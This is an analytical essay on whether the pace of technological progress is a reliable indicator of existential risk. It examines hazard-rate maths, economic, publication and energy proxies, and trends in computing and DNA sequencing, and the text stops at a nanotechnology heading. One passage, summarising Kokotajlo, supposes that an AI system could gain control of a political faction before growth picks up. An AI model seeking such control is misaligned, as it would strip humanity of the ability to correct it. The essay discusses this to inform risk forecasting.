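# The speed of technological progress as an indicator of existential risk

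## Why the speed of progress is taken as a sign of danger

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers who study such events have suggested roughly estimating their probability from the speed at which technology advances. They would track how fast the costs of computing and reading DNA fall and how fast robots and AI systems improve, and treat any acceleration as a warning. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, give the plainest version, a model that converts a technology's doubling time into a probability of catastrophe. The underlying worry is common in the field. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, write that researchers who take near-term extinction seriously do so largely because technology develops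 quickly. The question now matters in practice too, because AI developers use the pace of AI progress as a trigger in their safety policies.

The inference from speed to danger needs four premises:

1. Technology is the main source of new existential danger.
2. Observers can measure the pace of technology.
3. Faster progress means more danger per year.
4. More danger per year means a lower chance of long-run survival.

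Even if technology is the main danger, faster progress may not increase that danger. Faster progress brings forward the ability to engineer a pathogen, but it also brings forward the vaccine. The evidence about where the danger comes from is fairly good, but it does not show whether the danger grows with the speed of progress.

### Danger per year and danger in total

"Danger per year" has an exact counterpart, the hazard rate: the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over a period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic study of whether faster growth endangers civilisation, use the standard link between the two and survival:

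$$S = e^{-X}, \qquad X = \int_0^T \delta_t \, dt$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the hazard rate at time $t$, $X$ is the cumulative risk up to time $T$, and $S$ is the probability of surviving to time $T$.

At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk over a century is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the chance of survival is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. (Adding the annual risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high because the world can end only once.) The same hazard leaves a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. No constant hazard above zero, however small, allows a civilisation to survive indefinitely. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, a civilisation has a chance of lasting only if its hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough for the cumulative risk to stay finite.

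The formula also shows that a higher annual hazard lowers the chance of long-run survival if it lasts as long as the lower one would have, but may not if it ends sooner. Suppose a civilisation faces a hazard of 0.2% a year for forty years and is safe afterwards. Its cumulative risk is 0.08 and its chance of catastrophe is 7.7%, which is lower than over a century at half the hazard. Whether faster progress shortens the dangerous period depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it.

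### Why nobody measures the danger directly

Insurers estimate hazard rates by counting failures, but human extinction has never happened, so a different method is needed. Statisticians have formulas for records without failures. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses one that puts the probability of failure per period at $1/(3n)$, where $n$ is the number of periods that have passed safely. For the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, this gives about 2 in a million per year. For nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old in 2022, it gives about 0.4% per year. For any ten-year-old technology, whether a vaccine or a weapon, it gives 3.3% per year. Because the estimate depends only on the length of the record, it is least informative about the newest technologies, which are the ones that worry people most.

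A second difficulty is that every observer looks back on a past without extinction, however likely extinction was, and nobody can count the worlds where it happened. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that people will systematically underestimate how often such events occur. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, think the problem is small. They modelled it by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or writing, before anyone could date fossils and estimate the risk. If that step can happen early by chance, the few people who reach it in a high-hazard world will mostly have reached it quickly, and they will look back on a short past. Our past is long, so it is still evidence against a high hazard. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises their most cautious upper bound by a factor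 of only about 1.2. The bias becomes severe if the step practically cannot happen early, but they find that hard to believe, because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that the historical record suffers from this bias at all. The short record of new technologies is a much more serious difficulty than this bias.

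The remaining option is to ask people who know the subject, but their answers differ widely. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It ran from June through October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run. Although participants talked for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, neither group changed the other's views much. Specialists also disagree among themselves. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite a survey of 2,778 AI authors in which between 38% and 51%, depending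 on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad from advanced AI. For engineered pathogens, they report one published judgement of "extremely low" and another of 1 in 30 for the coming century.

Some philosophers have tried to estimate how long humanity will last without using evidence about particular hazards. If the present is a random moment in humanity's existence, then with 95% confidence it falls in the middle 95% of that span, so the time remaining is between one thirty-ninth of the time elapsed and thirty-nine times it. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, puts this range at 5,100 to 7.8 million more years and remarks that it is too wide to be very informative. He also doubts that the present is a random moment, given how population and technology have changed in recent decades.

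Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found no single best method among those used to produce them. A growth curve looks attractive by comparison because it has data points and anyone can add the next one.

### How much of the danger comes from technology

The best numerical support for the claim that technology is the main source of danger comes from humanity's survival record, which provides a good deal of evidence about old hazards, though very little about new technologies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant natural hazard $\mu$, covering asteroids, volcanoes, disease and anything nobody has thought of. The chance of surviving $t$ years is then $e^{-\mu t}$, and a rate that makes our survival so far very improbable is probably too high. The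 genus *Homo* is about two million years old. A hazard of 1 in 870,000 per year would have given it roughly a 10% chance of lasting this long, so the true natural hazard is likely lower.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote only that figure of 1 in 870,000 per year, as do ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, but it is the most optimistic of several. If the record begins with *Homo sapiens* 200,000 years ago, the same 10% standard gives 1 in 87,000. With that shorter record and a standard of one in a million, the bound is 1 in 14,000. One reason to prefer the looser bounds is that the genus survived for two million years, but two of its species, *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis*, went extinct. Another is that the highest of the mammalian extinction rates that the paper uses as a check, 1.8 per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 per year. That is above the 1 in 870,000 bound, though far below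 1 in 14,000. Over a century, the 1 in 870,000 bound allows a risk of roughly 0.01%, and the 1 in 14,000 bound allows roughly 0.7%.

A low natural hazard makes technology the main source of danger only if the technological hazard is higher, and the evidence for that is weaker. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand leads to extinction, the hazard that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on the natural hazard. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and they concede that any estimate for human-made risks relies far more on speculation.

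Baum disputes the natural side of the comparison. The bound covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined, and in his view the danger from natural events has not stayed constant, because the population they strike has changed so much. We can learn little about how a global economy would cope with an eruption from the fact that bands of hunter-gatherers survived one. He adds that a permanent collapse of civilisation could matter nearly as much as extinction, and civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old, so most of the 200,000-year record provides no evidence about that risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had partly anticipated these objections. They mention an asteroid strike that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack, and a local disease that modern travel spreads worldwide. They reply that for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of extinction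 today, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by between 14 and 870, and that most of the danger would then be human-made anyway.

That answer preserves the claim that the danger is mostly human-made, but it changes what the claim means. The danger Baum describes comes from dependence on existing trade, transport and infrastructure. The chapter *Governing Boring Apocalypses* similarly argues that existential outcomes may grow out of ordinary social vulnerabilities and their interactions, many of which look harmless on their own. A society can become more fragile in this way even in a decade without inventions, and a measure of the speed of invention would not show it. The premise is sound enough if "technology" includes all the systems of modern life, but weaker if the word means only the fast-moving fields whose progress people propose to track.

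### Level, rate and acceleration

Discussions of "exponential technology" tend to conflate three quantities. The level of technology is what a civilisation can do at a given time. The rate of progress is how much that level rises each year, and acceleration is an increase in that rate. If the number of laboratories able to make a dangerous virus rises from 100 to 140, 170 and then 190 over three years, the level is at a record high. The rate is still positive, but it has fallen from 40 new laboratories a year to 30 and then 20, so acceleration is negative.

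Suppose the number of laboratories is still growing, but half as many open each year as before. Whether the hazard is growing depends on what causes accidents. If every working laboratory has the same small chance of an accident each year, the hazard grows with the total number of laboratories. If accidents happen mostly in a laboratory's first year, while the staff are learning, the hazard depends on the rate at which laboratories open, so it has halved. If accidents happen because inspectors planned for last year's number of new laboratories and got more, the hazard depends on acceleration, and it has fallen because the inspectors now have more time than they need.

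When a quantity doubles every two years, its yearly increase also doubles every two years, and so does the yearly increase in that increase. A hazard that followed the quantity's level, its rate of increase, or its acceleration would therefore trace the same curve, up to a constant. Decades of smooth doubling in computing cannot show which of the three matters, because their effects can be told apart only when growth speeds up or slows down. By the definition used here, the rate of progress rises throughout a period of steady doubling, even though a constant doubling time sounds like a constant pace.

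### What a good indicator has to do

Speed could be connected with danger in several ways. It might be a cause, if haste leaves less time to test a product or write rules for it. It might be only an indicator that rises with the danger because something else drives both, as when rivalry between two states makes them fund research heavily and also makes them careless. Or it might be a proxy, a quantity measured in place of another that nobody can measure directly. For example, the price of DNA synthesis could serve as a proxy for the number of people able to build a pathogen. These differences matter to anyone trying to reduce the danger, because slowing progress helps only if speed is a cause.

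An indicator can be useful even if it causes nothing, provided it meets certain tests. It has to be measurable in a way that gives different people the same result. Ease of use is not enough. Beard and colleagues judge methods of estimating existential risk by their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, their accessibility to small research groups and their usefulness for policy. Arguments from humanity's place in its own history, like the one that estimates humanity will last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years, score high on accessibility and very low on the other three.

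An indicator of existential risk also has to change before the harm occurs, early enough for people to respond. This requirement is absolute for extinction, because nobody would be left to act on a late signal. It is hard to check in advance whether an indicator will meet it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues observe that a century ago, the existential risks from nuclear weapons and climate change might have seemed extremely implausible. An observer at the time would therefore hardly have known which trends to track.

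The hardest test for an indicator is whether it still tracks the harm when conditions change. Counts of nuclear warheads can fail this test. The world total has fallen from over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500, so anyone using it as a proxy for the danger of nuclear war would conclude that the danger had fallen greatly. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe continuing concern that the risk remains high, citing tension between the nuclear powers, lapsing treaties and new technology that might upset the strategic balance. The danger now depends heavily on factors like these, which even an accurate warhead count leaves out.

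Beard and colleagues note that assessing an existential risk can change it, since people who take a threat seriously work harder to reduce it. If governments respond to rapid progress in biotechnology by tightening control of laboratories, progress may continue while the hazard falls. Any relation between the two in earlier data would then no longer hold.

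## Output, publications and energy use as measures of overall progress

The level of technology has no unit. Anyone who wants to know how fast it is rising has to choose a proxy, and the three oldest are the value of what an economy produces, the number of papers and patents, and the amount of energy people use. Writers usually quote all three as growth rates. A growth rate of $g$ per year corresponds to a doubling time of $k$ years:

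$$k = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

A quantity that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. At 3% it doubles in about 23 years, and at 4% in about 18. These differences compound, so after 70 years the quantity will be about four, eight or sixteen times its original size, respectively.

A percentage growth rate can fall while the yearly gain rises. An economy of size 100 that grows by 3% adds 3, while one of size 200 that grows by 2% adds 4. Writers who report that progress is slowing usually mean that the percentage is falling, so their evidence is compatible with the yearly gain being higher than ever.

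### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services an economy produces in a year. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% growth in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, world output would double in 20 to 23 years.

The argument for measuring progress by output is that an invention matters when people use it. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019) contrasts Leonardo da Vinci's design for a flying machine, which had almost no effect on anyone, with the heavy plough, which raised harvests on the stiff soils of medieval northern Europe. Output weights each product by its market price, so nobody has to judge whether the plough was a bigger advance than the printing press.

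But GDP also changes for reasons that have little to do with technology. When women moved from unpaid work at home into paid jobs, GDP included the new work without subtracting the old. Cowen and Southwood put American household production at about 37% of GDP in 1965 and 23% in 2017, so measured growth over that period is too high. For 2026, the Fund expects the AI boom to offset some of the damage from high oil and gas prices, which the war in Iran has pushed up, but world growth will probably still be lower than in 2025. Anyone judging technology by GDP would then conclude that progress had slowed during an AI boom.

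Economists try to isolate the effect of technology by measuring total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined index of labour and capital. If a factory makes 3% more with the same workers and machines, its productivity has risen by 3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in American private business outside farming, output grew by 2.6% in 2025 and combined inputs by 1.7%, so productivity grew by 0.8% after rounding, down from 1.5% in 2024. Productivity growth averaged 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2007, 0.6% from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0% from 2019 to 2025.

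Productivity growth is the growth in output that remains after statisticians subtract the growth in measured inputs. Besides technology, it reflects influences such as returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses, according to the Bureau. Figures for single years are therefore nearly useless for measuring technological progress. In *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an annual series from FRED, the Federal Reserve's economic database, productivity growth was 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022 and 1.6% in 2023, but the fall in 2022 does not mean that American firms lost technology. The method also subtracts some technological progress, because the Bureau treats research and software as capital. Such intellectual property contributed 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in capital input in 2024. A firm's gain from better software can therefore appear as a larger input instead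 of higher productivity.

Whether output growth is slowing also depends on which countries are measured. Cowen and Southwood find that growth in many per-person measures is slowing in rich countries, and they quote the economist Robert Gordon's figures for the United States, where growth fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–2016. Over roughly the same half-century, total world output rose from well below $10 trillion to more than $80 trillion. Cowen and Southwood think its recent growth of 3% to 4% a year is faster than ever before, largely because poorer countries have been catching up. Both trends are relevant to existential risk, because growth in the most advanced economies is a rough guide to how quickly new abilities appear, while growth elsewhere shows how quickly more people can afford existing ones.

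### Why invention can run ahead of output

Alexander Fleming described penicillin in 1929, but nobody adapted it for medical use until the Second World War, according to *Faster, Faster*, a chapter of *The Big Change*, a history of American life up to about 1950. The chapter also describes older inventions coming into wide use. Electricity reached about 10% of American farms in 1935 and more than 85% in 1950, and few of the machines that families bought after the war were new in principle, so some of the growth of the 1940s came from inventions that were decades old.

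An indicator of existential risk has to give warning before the harm occurs. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that GDP may fail to do this. He criticizes the habit of defining powerful AI by its economic effect, for example as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. He argues that people need to know when the "point of no return" will come, after which humanity has lost most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but each may require different capabilities and follow them after a different delay, so anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why.

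Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth might come later. To speed up the whole economy, firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals, and the AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. But a single copy of a system could gain control of a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market, so those systems would add little to output. He adds that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world growth.

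Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output did not start rising steeply until about 1850. In a forum discussion of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a commenter said that growth was already picking up by 1700 and that data for individual countries would be more robust. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than the world total, since growth should accelerate there first, but he thought most of his points still held.

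Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return could come years after GDP growth picks up, and he warns against relying heavily on the colonial analogy. His argument still shows that although a jump in world growth to 20% a year would be strong evidence that technology had changed, continued growth of 3% is only weak evidence that it has not.

### Papers and patents

Researchers usually publish long before anyone sells a product, so counting papers avoids the wait for commercial use. In the 1950s and 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price concluded that science doubles in size every 10 to 15 years. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, checked this with the Web of Science database. They found that the number of papers published each year grew by about 3% a year between 1980 and 2012, a rate that doubles output in about 24 years. They also counted the works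 those papers cited, grouped by the year each cited work was published. That number grew by about 8% a year from the interwar period to the start of this century, doubling in about nine years. The 3% figure is probably too low, because the database covers only part of what scientists publish. The 8% figure is probably too high, because scientists seldom cite old papers, which makes early science look smaller than it was.

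In a later study of four databases combined, *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) estimated that the cumulative number of publications has grown by an average of 4.10% a year since the seventeenth century, doubling every 17.3 years. They found growth of 5.62% a year during the Industrial Revolution, 3.78% from 1881 to 1952 and 5.08% since then. A cumulative number cannot fall, even in a year when scientists publish much less than before.

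The Second World War is the most telling part of this record for existential risk, because publication slowed while scientists were developing the atomic bomb, the first technology that might plausibly end civilisation. Growth in British publications dropped to 2.62% a year between 1940 and 1948, and publication in the physical and technical sciences fell worldwide. Bornmann and colleagues note that research continued, possibly with more vigour, but that governments kept it secret. *Faster, Faster* estimates that the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, compressed perhaps a generation of work into less than five years.

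In peacetime, growth in the number of papers mostly reflects growth in the number of scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 researchers by Fanelli and Larivière, who found that, after adjusting for co-authors, scientists publish no more than they did a century ago. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that each researcher also contributes less to technology than before, so paper counts can overstate progress. They divided the growth rate of a technology or an economy by the effective number of researchers working on it. To double the density of computer chips, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in agriculture, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

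Bloom and colleagues show that counting inputs, such as researchers and research budgets, overstates progress. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, cites their work as evidence that innovation has slowed, but innovation need not have slowed, since chips kept doubling in density while the industry hired more people. The size of the decline in research productivity also depends on their use of percentages. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year, that amount is a shrinking percentage of a rising level, so research productivity falls by their definition. Singh (2022), in *Plea to publish less*, reports a similar contrast for the twentieth century, when the number of papers grew exponentially but the number of new ideas grew only linearly.

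In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored how disruptive 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were, based on how later work cites them. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper or its sources. Five cite only the paper, which suggests that it replaced its sources. Three cite both, and two cite only the sources. The paper's score is (5 − 3)/10, or 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Average scores for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

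Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) objected that a paper with no recorded references always gets the highest possible score, because the database can't show later papers citing its sources. Old records are more likely to lack references, and when Holst and colleagues removed the papers without any, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues have replied that the decline survives a correction for missing references. Until someone settles this dispute over the quality of old records, the score is a poor basis for claims about the speed of science.

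Unlike a paper, a patent requires an examiner to accept that an invention is new and useful. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 3.7 million patent applications worldwide in 2024, roughly half of them in China. But the number of applications also depends on fees, subsidies and legal strategy, and firms keep some of their most valuable methods secret, so patents are not necessarily a better guide to technology than papers. Bornmann and colleagues add that most alternatives to papers have almost no complete annual records going far back.

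AI has made the count of papers much harder to interpret. The preprint server arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026). Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then only two to double again. Submissions in the server's AI category grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026. The server's staff complain of thin papers and of "salami" papers, which split one piece of research into several. Gault (2026) reports that moderators are struggling to keep up. Since 1 October 2026 the server has allowed each person only two submissions a month, but it still received 42,000 papers that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint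 server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Any future change in the count will partly reflect this rule.

It is hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with those in the originals, and used the differences to identify scientists who had begun writing with AI. Those scientists' output was 36% to 60% higher, depending on the preprint server. But Renault and colleagues, cited in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), object that the method counts scientists as AI users from their first flagged paper, and scientists who are already writing more papers are more likely to have one flagged. In simulations where AI had no effect, the method still produced similar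 increases.

Much of the AI use also contributes to the research itself. The share of mathematics preprints whose authors disclose substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The same review cites a study of 41 million papers that links AI use to more papers and more citations, but also to narrower topics. The number of papers therefore reflects new research, faster writing and results split across several papers, in unknown proportions. A doubling of papers in two years does not establish whether the pace of science has doubled, or whether it has changed at all.

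### Energy

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration", by which the power at humanity's disposal grew faster and faster. *Faster, Faster* quotes his claim that world coal output, "in the form of utilized power", had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. This measure includes gains in efficiency, and by 1900 people were getting three to four times more power from each ton of coal than in 1840. Six doublings multiply utilized power by 64, so if better engines account for a factor of three or four, the tonnage rose only 16- to 21-fold and doubled every 14 or 15 years. A record of fuel use alone would therefore have missed much of the acceleration Adams described.

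Adams expected every American alive in 2000 to control unlimited power. If the power available had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown about a thousandfold in another century. Vinding cites the physicist Tom Murphy's estimate that American energy use grew by an average of 2.9% a year over some 350 years, and more slowly since about 1980. At 2.9% a year, energy use grows about 17-fold in a century. Worldwide energy demand grew by 2.2% in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, up from an average of 1.3% a year over the previous decade.

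The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked whole civilisations by energy use in 1964. At the top of his scale, a Type II civilisation uses the output of its star and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous:

$$K = \frac{\log_{10} P - 6}{10}$$

Here $P$ is power in watts. Humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, which gives a $K$ of about 0.73. A tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to $K$ and takes about a century at 2.3% annual growth. The scale is too coarse to serve as a warning, because even if energy use had doubled in the decade that produced the atomic bomb, $K$ would have risen by only 0.03.

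Murphy also calculated how long energy use could keep growing by 2.3% a year. Meeting demand would require covering all of the Earth's land with solar panels within about 350 years, and capturing the entire output of the Sun within 1,350 years. Growth in energy use has to end at some point, but invention could continue afterwards.

Energy use is an unreliable measure of technological progress because gains in efficiency can either lower or raise energy use. A new computer may do far more than an old one on less electricity, so measuring progress by energy use would count that improvement as a decline. But when efficiency makes a service cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total energy consumption rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Energy use may be a more reliable measure for machines whose efficiency has little room to improve, such as electric motors, which Vinding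 puts at about 90% efficiency.

Data centres' electricity use is a narrower measure that avoids some of these problems. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The projection implies growth of nearly 16% a year and a doubling time of just under five years, which is much closer to the pace of a field that worries people than growth in world energy use is. But the Agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back construction, so the measure depends on infrastructure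 and supply as well as on AI research. It also leaves out improvements that let the same electricity do more computing.

### Different answers for the same years

The proxies disagree about whether progress has sped up or slowed down, as well as about how fast it is:

| Proxy | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 2000–07 | 1.3% | 54 years |
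| US total factor productivity | 2007–19 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| US total factor productivity | 2019–25 | 1.0% | 70 years |
| All publications, cumulative | 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14 years |
| arXiv submissions in September | 2016–24 | 9.6% | 7.5 years |
| arXiv submissions in September | 2024–26 | 40% | 2 years |

Measures of overall progress conflict, so someone who chose one after seeing the figures could report acceleration, a steady pace or a slowdown. American productivity growth fell by more than half after 2007, but Bornmann and colleagues found no change of pace in the publication record at any time between 1952 and 2018. More recently, annual growth in preprints has quadrupled, while productivity growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour worked, a simpler measure of productivity,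 rose by an unremarkable 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

### A dashboard of many measures

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, has proposed a dashboard of several measures. He had earlier counted technological revolutions to argue that progress was slowing, but he conceded that the count depends on definitions, since the light bulb and the electric motor could be two revolutions or parts of one. The dashboard would show consumption per head of metals, concrete, plastics, energy and bandwidth, passenger and freight transport per head, food produced per farm worker, and the age-adjusted death rate. It contains no prices, so inflation cannot distort it, and it covers industries that any single measure would leave out. Crawford already had figures for energy and for deaths from infectious disease, and both had stagnated.

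Readers objected that most of the items on the list are things people use up. Cars have improved greatly in fifty years without containing much more metal, and a country where nearly every adult owns a car will not buy many more, however good they become. Crawford answered that better and cheaper products usually lead people to buy more, at least for a time, but he acknowledged that the measures leave out quality.

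A dashboard gives a single answer only if someone decides how much each measure counts. Suppose bandwidth grows by 30% a year and the other eight measures by 1%. The average is 4.2% and the median is 1%, with almost all of the difference due to bandwidth. Participants in the online discussion *Is technological change accelerating?* ran into the same problem when they compared inventions without using numbers. One thought the years from 1890 to 1905 had been exceptionally fast because they brought radio and the car. Another answered with the transistor, the laser and the satellite, from the mid-twentieth century, but nobody could say how to weigh one set of inventions against the other.

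Weighting each item by what people spend on it would bring back most of GDP's faults. A study of existential risk would naturally weight each item by how much it adds to the danger, but that requires knowing which technologies are dangerous, and by how much, and having them on the list. A new method that let a small laboratory build a dangerous virus cheaply would use hardly any metal, concrete or freight, and all nine of Crawford's measures could remain unchanged until someone released the virus.

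## Measures of progress in computing, biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics and AI

An alternative to measuring progress as a whole is to follow the fields that worry people one at a time. Writers on existential risk usually name five. Each has a series that is easy to compile, and they use it as a proxy for a dangerous ability:

| Field | Usual series | Recent figure | Doubling time | Dangerous ability |
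|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Transistors on a chip | 208 billion (2024) | 2 years | Training powerful AI, simulating weapons |
| Biotechnology | Cost of reading a human genome | $525 (2022) | Halved every 14 months, 2001–22 | Engineering a pathogen |
| Nanotechnology | Patents | Over 1 million granted, 2000–25 | 2.3 years for yearly applications, 2000–08 | Machines that build atom by atom |
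| Robotics | Industrial robots in use | 4.66 million (2024) | 8 years | Fighting or working without human supervision |
| AI | METR's time horizon | About a working week (2026) | 3.6 months | Carrying out long projects without people |

The doubling times are not comparable across fields. Doubling the number of robots and halving the price of sequencing a genome may bring the corresponding dangers closer by very different amounts, or not at all.

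### Computing

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a microchip had doubled in a year, and he predicted that this would continue for a time. He lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975, as Vaclav Smil recounts in *Moore's Curse* in IEEE Spectrum, and the pattern is now called Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip had 208 billion in 2024, a little over 26 doublings in 53 years, or about one every two years.

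A transistor count can rise because engineers fit more transistors into the same area or because they make the chip bigger. Blackwell, for example, consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together. The count also leaves out price, and buyers care more about price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. In *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) found that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Over twenty years, that rate gives a 256-fold improvement, compared with 1,024-fold for doubling every two years.

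Neither series measures what people achieve with the computing they buy. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time computing power grew tenfold:

$$Y = a + b \log_{10} C$$

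Here $Y$ is performance, $C$ is computing power and $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power. In weather forecasting, ten times the computing power improves three-day forecasts by a third of a degree. In chess, $b$ is 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year, a factor of $10^{0.14}$, so the formula predicts a gain of about 34 points a year, compared with an actual gain of 37.6.

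Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess performance, and between 49% and 94% across the five fields. These shares may overstate the contribution of hardware, because programs improved over the same decades as computers and the two effects are hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program, running on an ordinary computer from 1994, would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. Weather forecasting offers better evidence that computing is a cause. Thompson points out that the American weather agency installs its bigger computers all at once, and that its forecasts then improve abruptly (Zewe, *Q&A*, 2022).

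Whether a constant gain per tenfold increase in computing counts as slow depends on the unit. A lead of 242 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Each tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points and so multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by four, which means that steady progress in points is exponential progress in odds. For a dangerous use of computing, the relevant unit would be something like the time or the number of experts that a weapon project needs, and there is no evidence about that from any of the five fields.

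### Biotechnology

The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, $7 million in October 2007, less than $8,000 in October 2011 and $525 in May 2022. The cost halved every 14 months on average, but very unevenly. It fell about 900-fold in the four years after October 2007, as laboratories adopted a new generation of machines, and little more than twofold between late 2015 and May 2022. Judged by this measure alone, biotechnology would seem to have surged around 2010 and slowed sharply afterwards, although the gene-editing method CRISPR, one of the field's most important advances, spread through laboratories from 2012.

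Engineering a pathogen requires writing DNA as well as reading it, but people who worry about engineered pathogens cite the cost curve for reading because it is so steep. Between the early 2000s and the late 2010s, the price of made-to-order genes fell from several dollars per base, or letter, to roughly ten cents, while reading DNA became tens of thousands of times cheaper. The price of made-to-order genes has changed fairly little since. Reading and writing use different machines and chemistry, so a breakthrough in one need not affect the price of the other.

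Even the price of synthesizing DNA is a poor guide to the ability to make an organism. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium that ran on a synthetic genome of about a million bases. The project took about 15 years and cost around $40 million. At a dollar per base, the DNA would have accounted for about $1 million. Much of the rest went on skilled work and on finding out why earlier attempts had failed, and a single wrong base once delayed the team for months. A better proxy would be how many people can complete such a project and how long it takes them, but no regular data series measures this.

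Cheap sequencing still matters because it gives biologists more genomes to study and lets them check the DNA they have synthesized. It also helps public health agencies identify a new disease quickly. A fall in the price of sequencing could therefore accompany either an increase or a decrease in danger.

### Nanotechnology

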